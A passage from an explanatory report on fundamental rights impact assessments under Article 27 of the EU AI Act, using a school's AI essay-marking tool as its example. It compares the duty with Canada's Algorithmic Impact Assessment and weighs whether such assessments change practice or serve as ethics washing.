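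| The assessment must describe | What the school might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | Teachers consider the suggested mark when they grade end-of-term essays |
| How long and how often | One school year, three essays per pupil |
| The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | All pupils, especially those still learning the language of instruction |
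| The specific risks of harm to them | Pupils with good arguments and weak grammar get marks that are too low |
| Human oversight | The teacher reads the essay and notes her own mark before she sees the suggestion |
| What the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | The deputy head suspends the tool, and a second teacher re-marks disputed essays |

If any of this changes, the school must update its assessment. It must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. It can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, in similar cases, and needn't repeat work already done for a data protection assessment.

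The duty under Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, but not for critical infrastructure. *Recital 96* gives education as an example of a public service, so the duty covers some private schools. Banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life or health cover must also comply. An ordinary company that screens job applicants with AI generally has no such duty, although the system's provider must manage risks to fundamental rights under Article 9.

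It isn't always clear whether a system counts as high-risk. The Act includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, so a tool that suggests marks would probably qualify, while one that only comments on drafts is harder to classify. Providers can also exempt a system if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Providers make this judgement themselves and have to register it. In FRA's interviews, people sometimes disagreed about how to classify the same system.

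No organisation has to comply with Article 27 yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU passed an amendment postponing it to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the questionnaire deployers will have to use is still a draft, open for comments until 15 January 2027. The Commission is looking for deployers to try the draft on their own systems,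 which could provide the first evidence of whether it helps them find anything.

Even a perfectly completed assessment differs from harm-aware prototyping in several ways. The deployer completes it, often long after someone else designed the system. By then, a school may have signed a contract and trained its teachers. None of the six elements requires the deployer to consult the people affected, and Article 27 itself does not forbid use when the risks are serious, though other laws might. The fourth element covers risks to categories of people. A school could list pupils with weak grammar under it, but might not think to include that its whole writing course could gradually shift towards whatever the tool rewards.

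### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has had a comparable duty for longer, since its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people. The assessment is an online questionnaire about the project, the system, its data and its likely effects. Its score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more human involvement in decisions and approval from more senior officials. Departments must also publish their results.

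The Canadian form therefore links an assessment to specific consequences, which Article 27 does not do directly. But departments score their own projects, so a team that wants to launch quickly has a reason to choose answers that lead to a lower level. Because the results are published, outsiders may spot this if they know enough about the system to tell when an answer is too optimistic. The directive covers only the federal government, so it wouldn't apply to a teacher's essay tool.

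### A moment to stop, or a rubber stamp?

Critics call an ethical exercise "ethics washing" when it makes an organisation look responsible without changing what it does. They worry that an assessment can make a product seem legitimate when managers have already decided to launch it, because a completed form reassures clients and regulators whatever it contains. The team that filled in its templates afterwards for its clients is a small example of this. In an earlier study that Nahar and colleagues cite, a practitioner said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox".

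Defenders reply that even a dull form creates a record and gives someone a chance to object. A designer who is reluctant to interrupt a meeting may find it easier to answer a question on a form that everyone fills in. If the harm later occurs, the form shows who knew about the risk and what they decided. FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, goes further in the agency's report, saying that assessing fundamental rights leads to better-performing technology, but FRA did not compare the performance of assessed and unassessed systems. Several interviewees also expected the AI Act to help providers build better AI, though its rules did not yet apply to them.

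A company that expects its form to be used against it in court may ask its lawyers to write the form, and they'll probably keep it vague. Regulators could reduce this problem by being more lenient with companies that describe a risk honestly and then take reasonable precautions than with companies that leave the risk out.

Making assessments compulsory would not settle the dispute. One provider told FRA that it had not developed internal guidelines on fundamental rights because its customers showed too little interest. But an expert who helps organisations assess their systems said that many clients request checks beyond those the Act requires. A legal duty would make uninterested organisations carry out assessments, though they might treat them as a formality. When NeurIPS required impact statements, about one paper in ten effectively opted out. Riehle, summarising FRA's report for the legal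 journal eucrim, also mentions that organisations may comply only minimally when they assess themselves.

FRA therefore wants independent bodies with enough money and expertise to check the assessments. It had already found that some data protection authorities struggle with their existing duties. An authority with few staff could still read a random sample of forms closely and ask for the evidence behind them.

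A field study could also record when each review began, who had the power to refuse, and what the organisation changed as a result. A company that reports 200 completed reviews has shown only that its staff completed the paperwork. If none of the reviews led to a change, they probably came too late or nobody was free to act on them, although it is possible that all the products were harmless.
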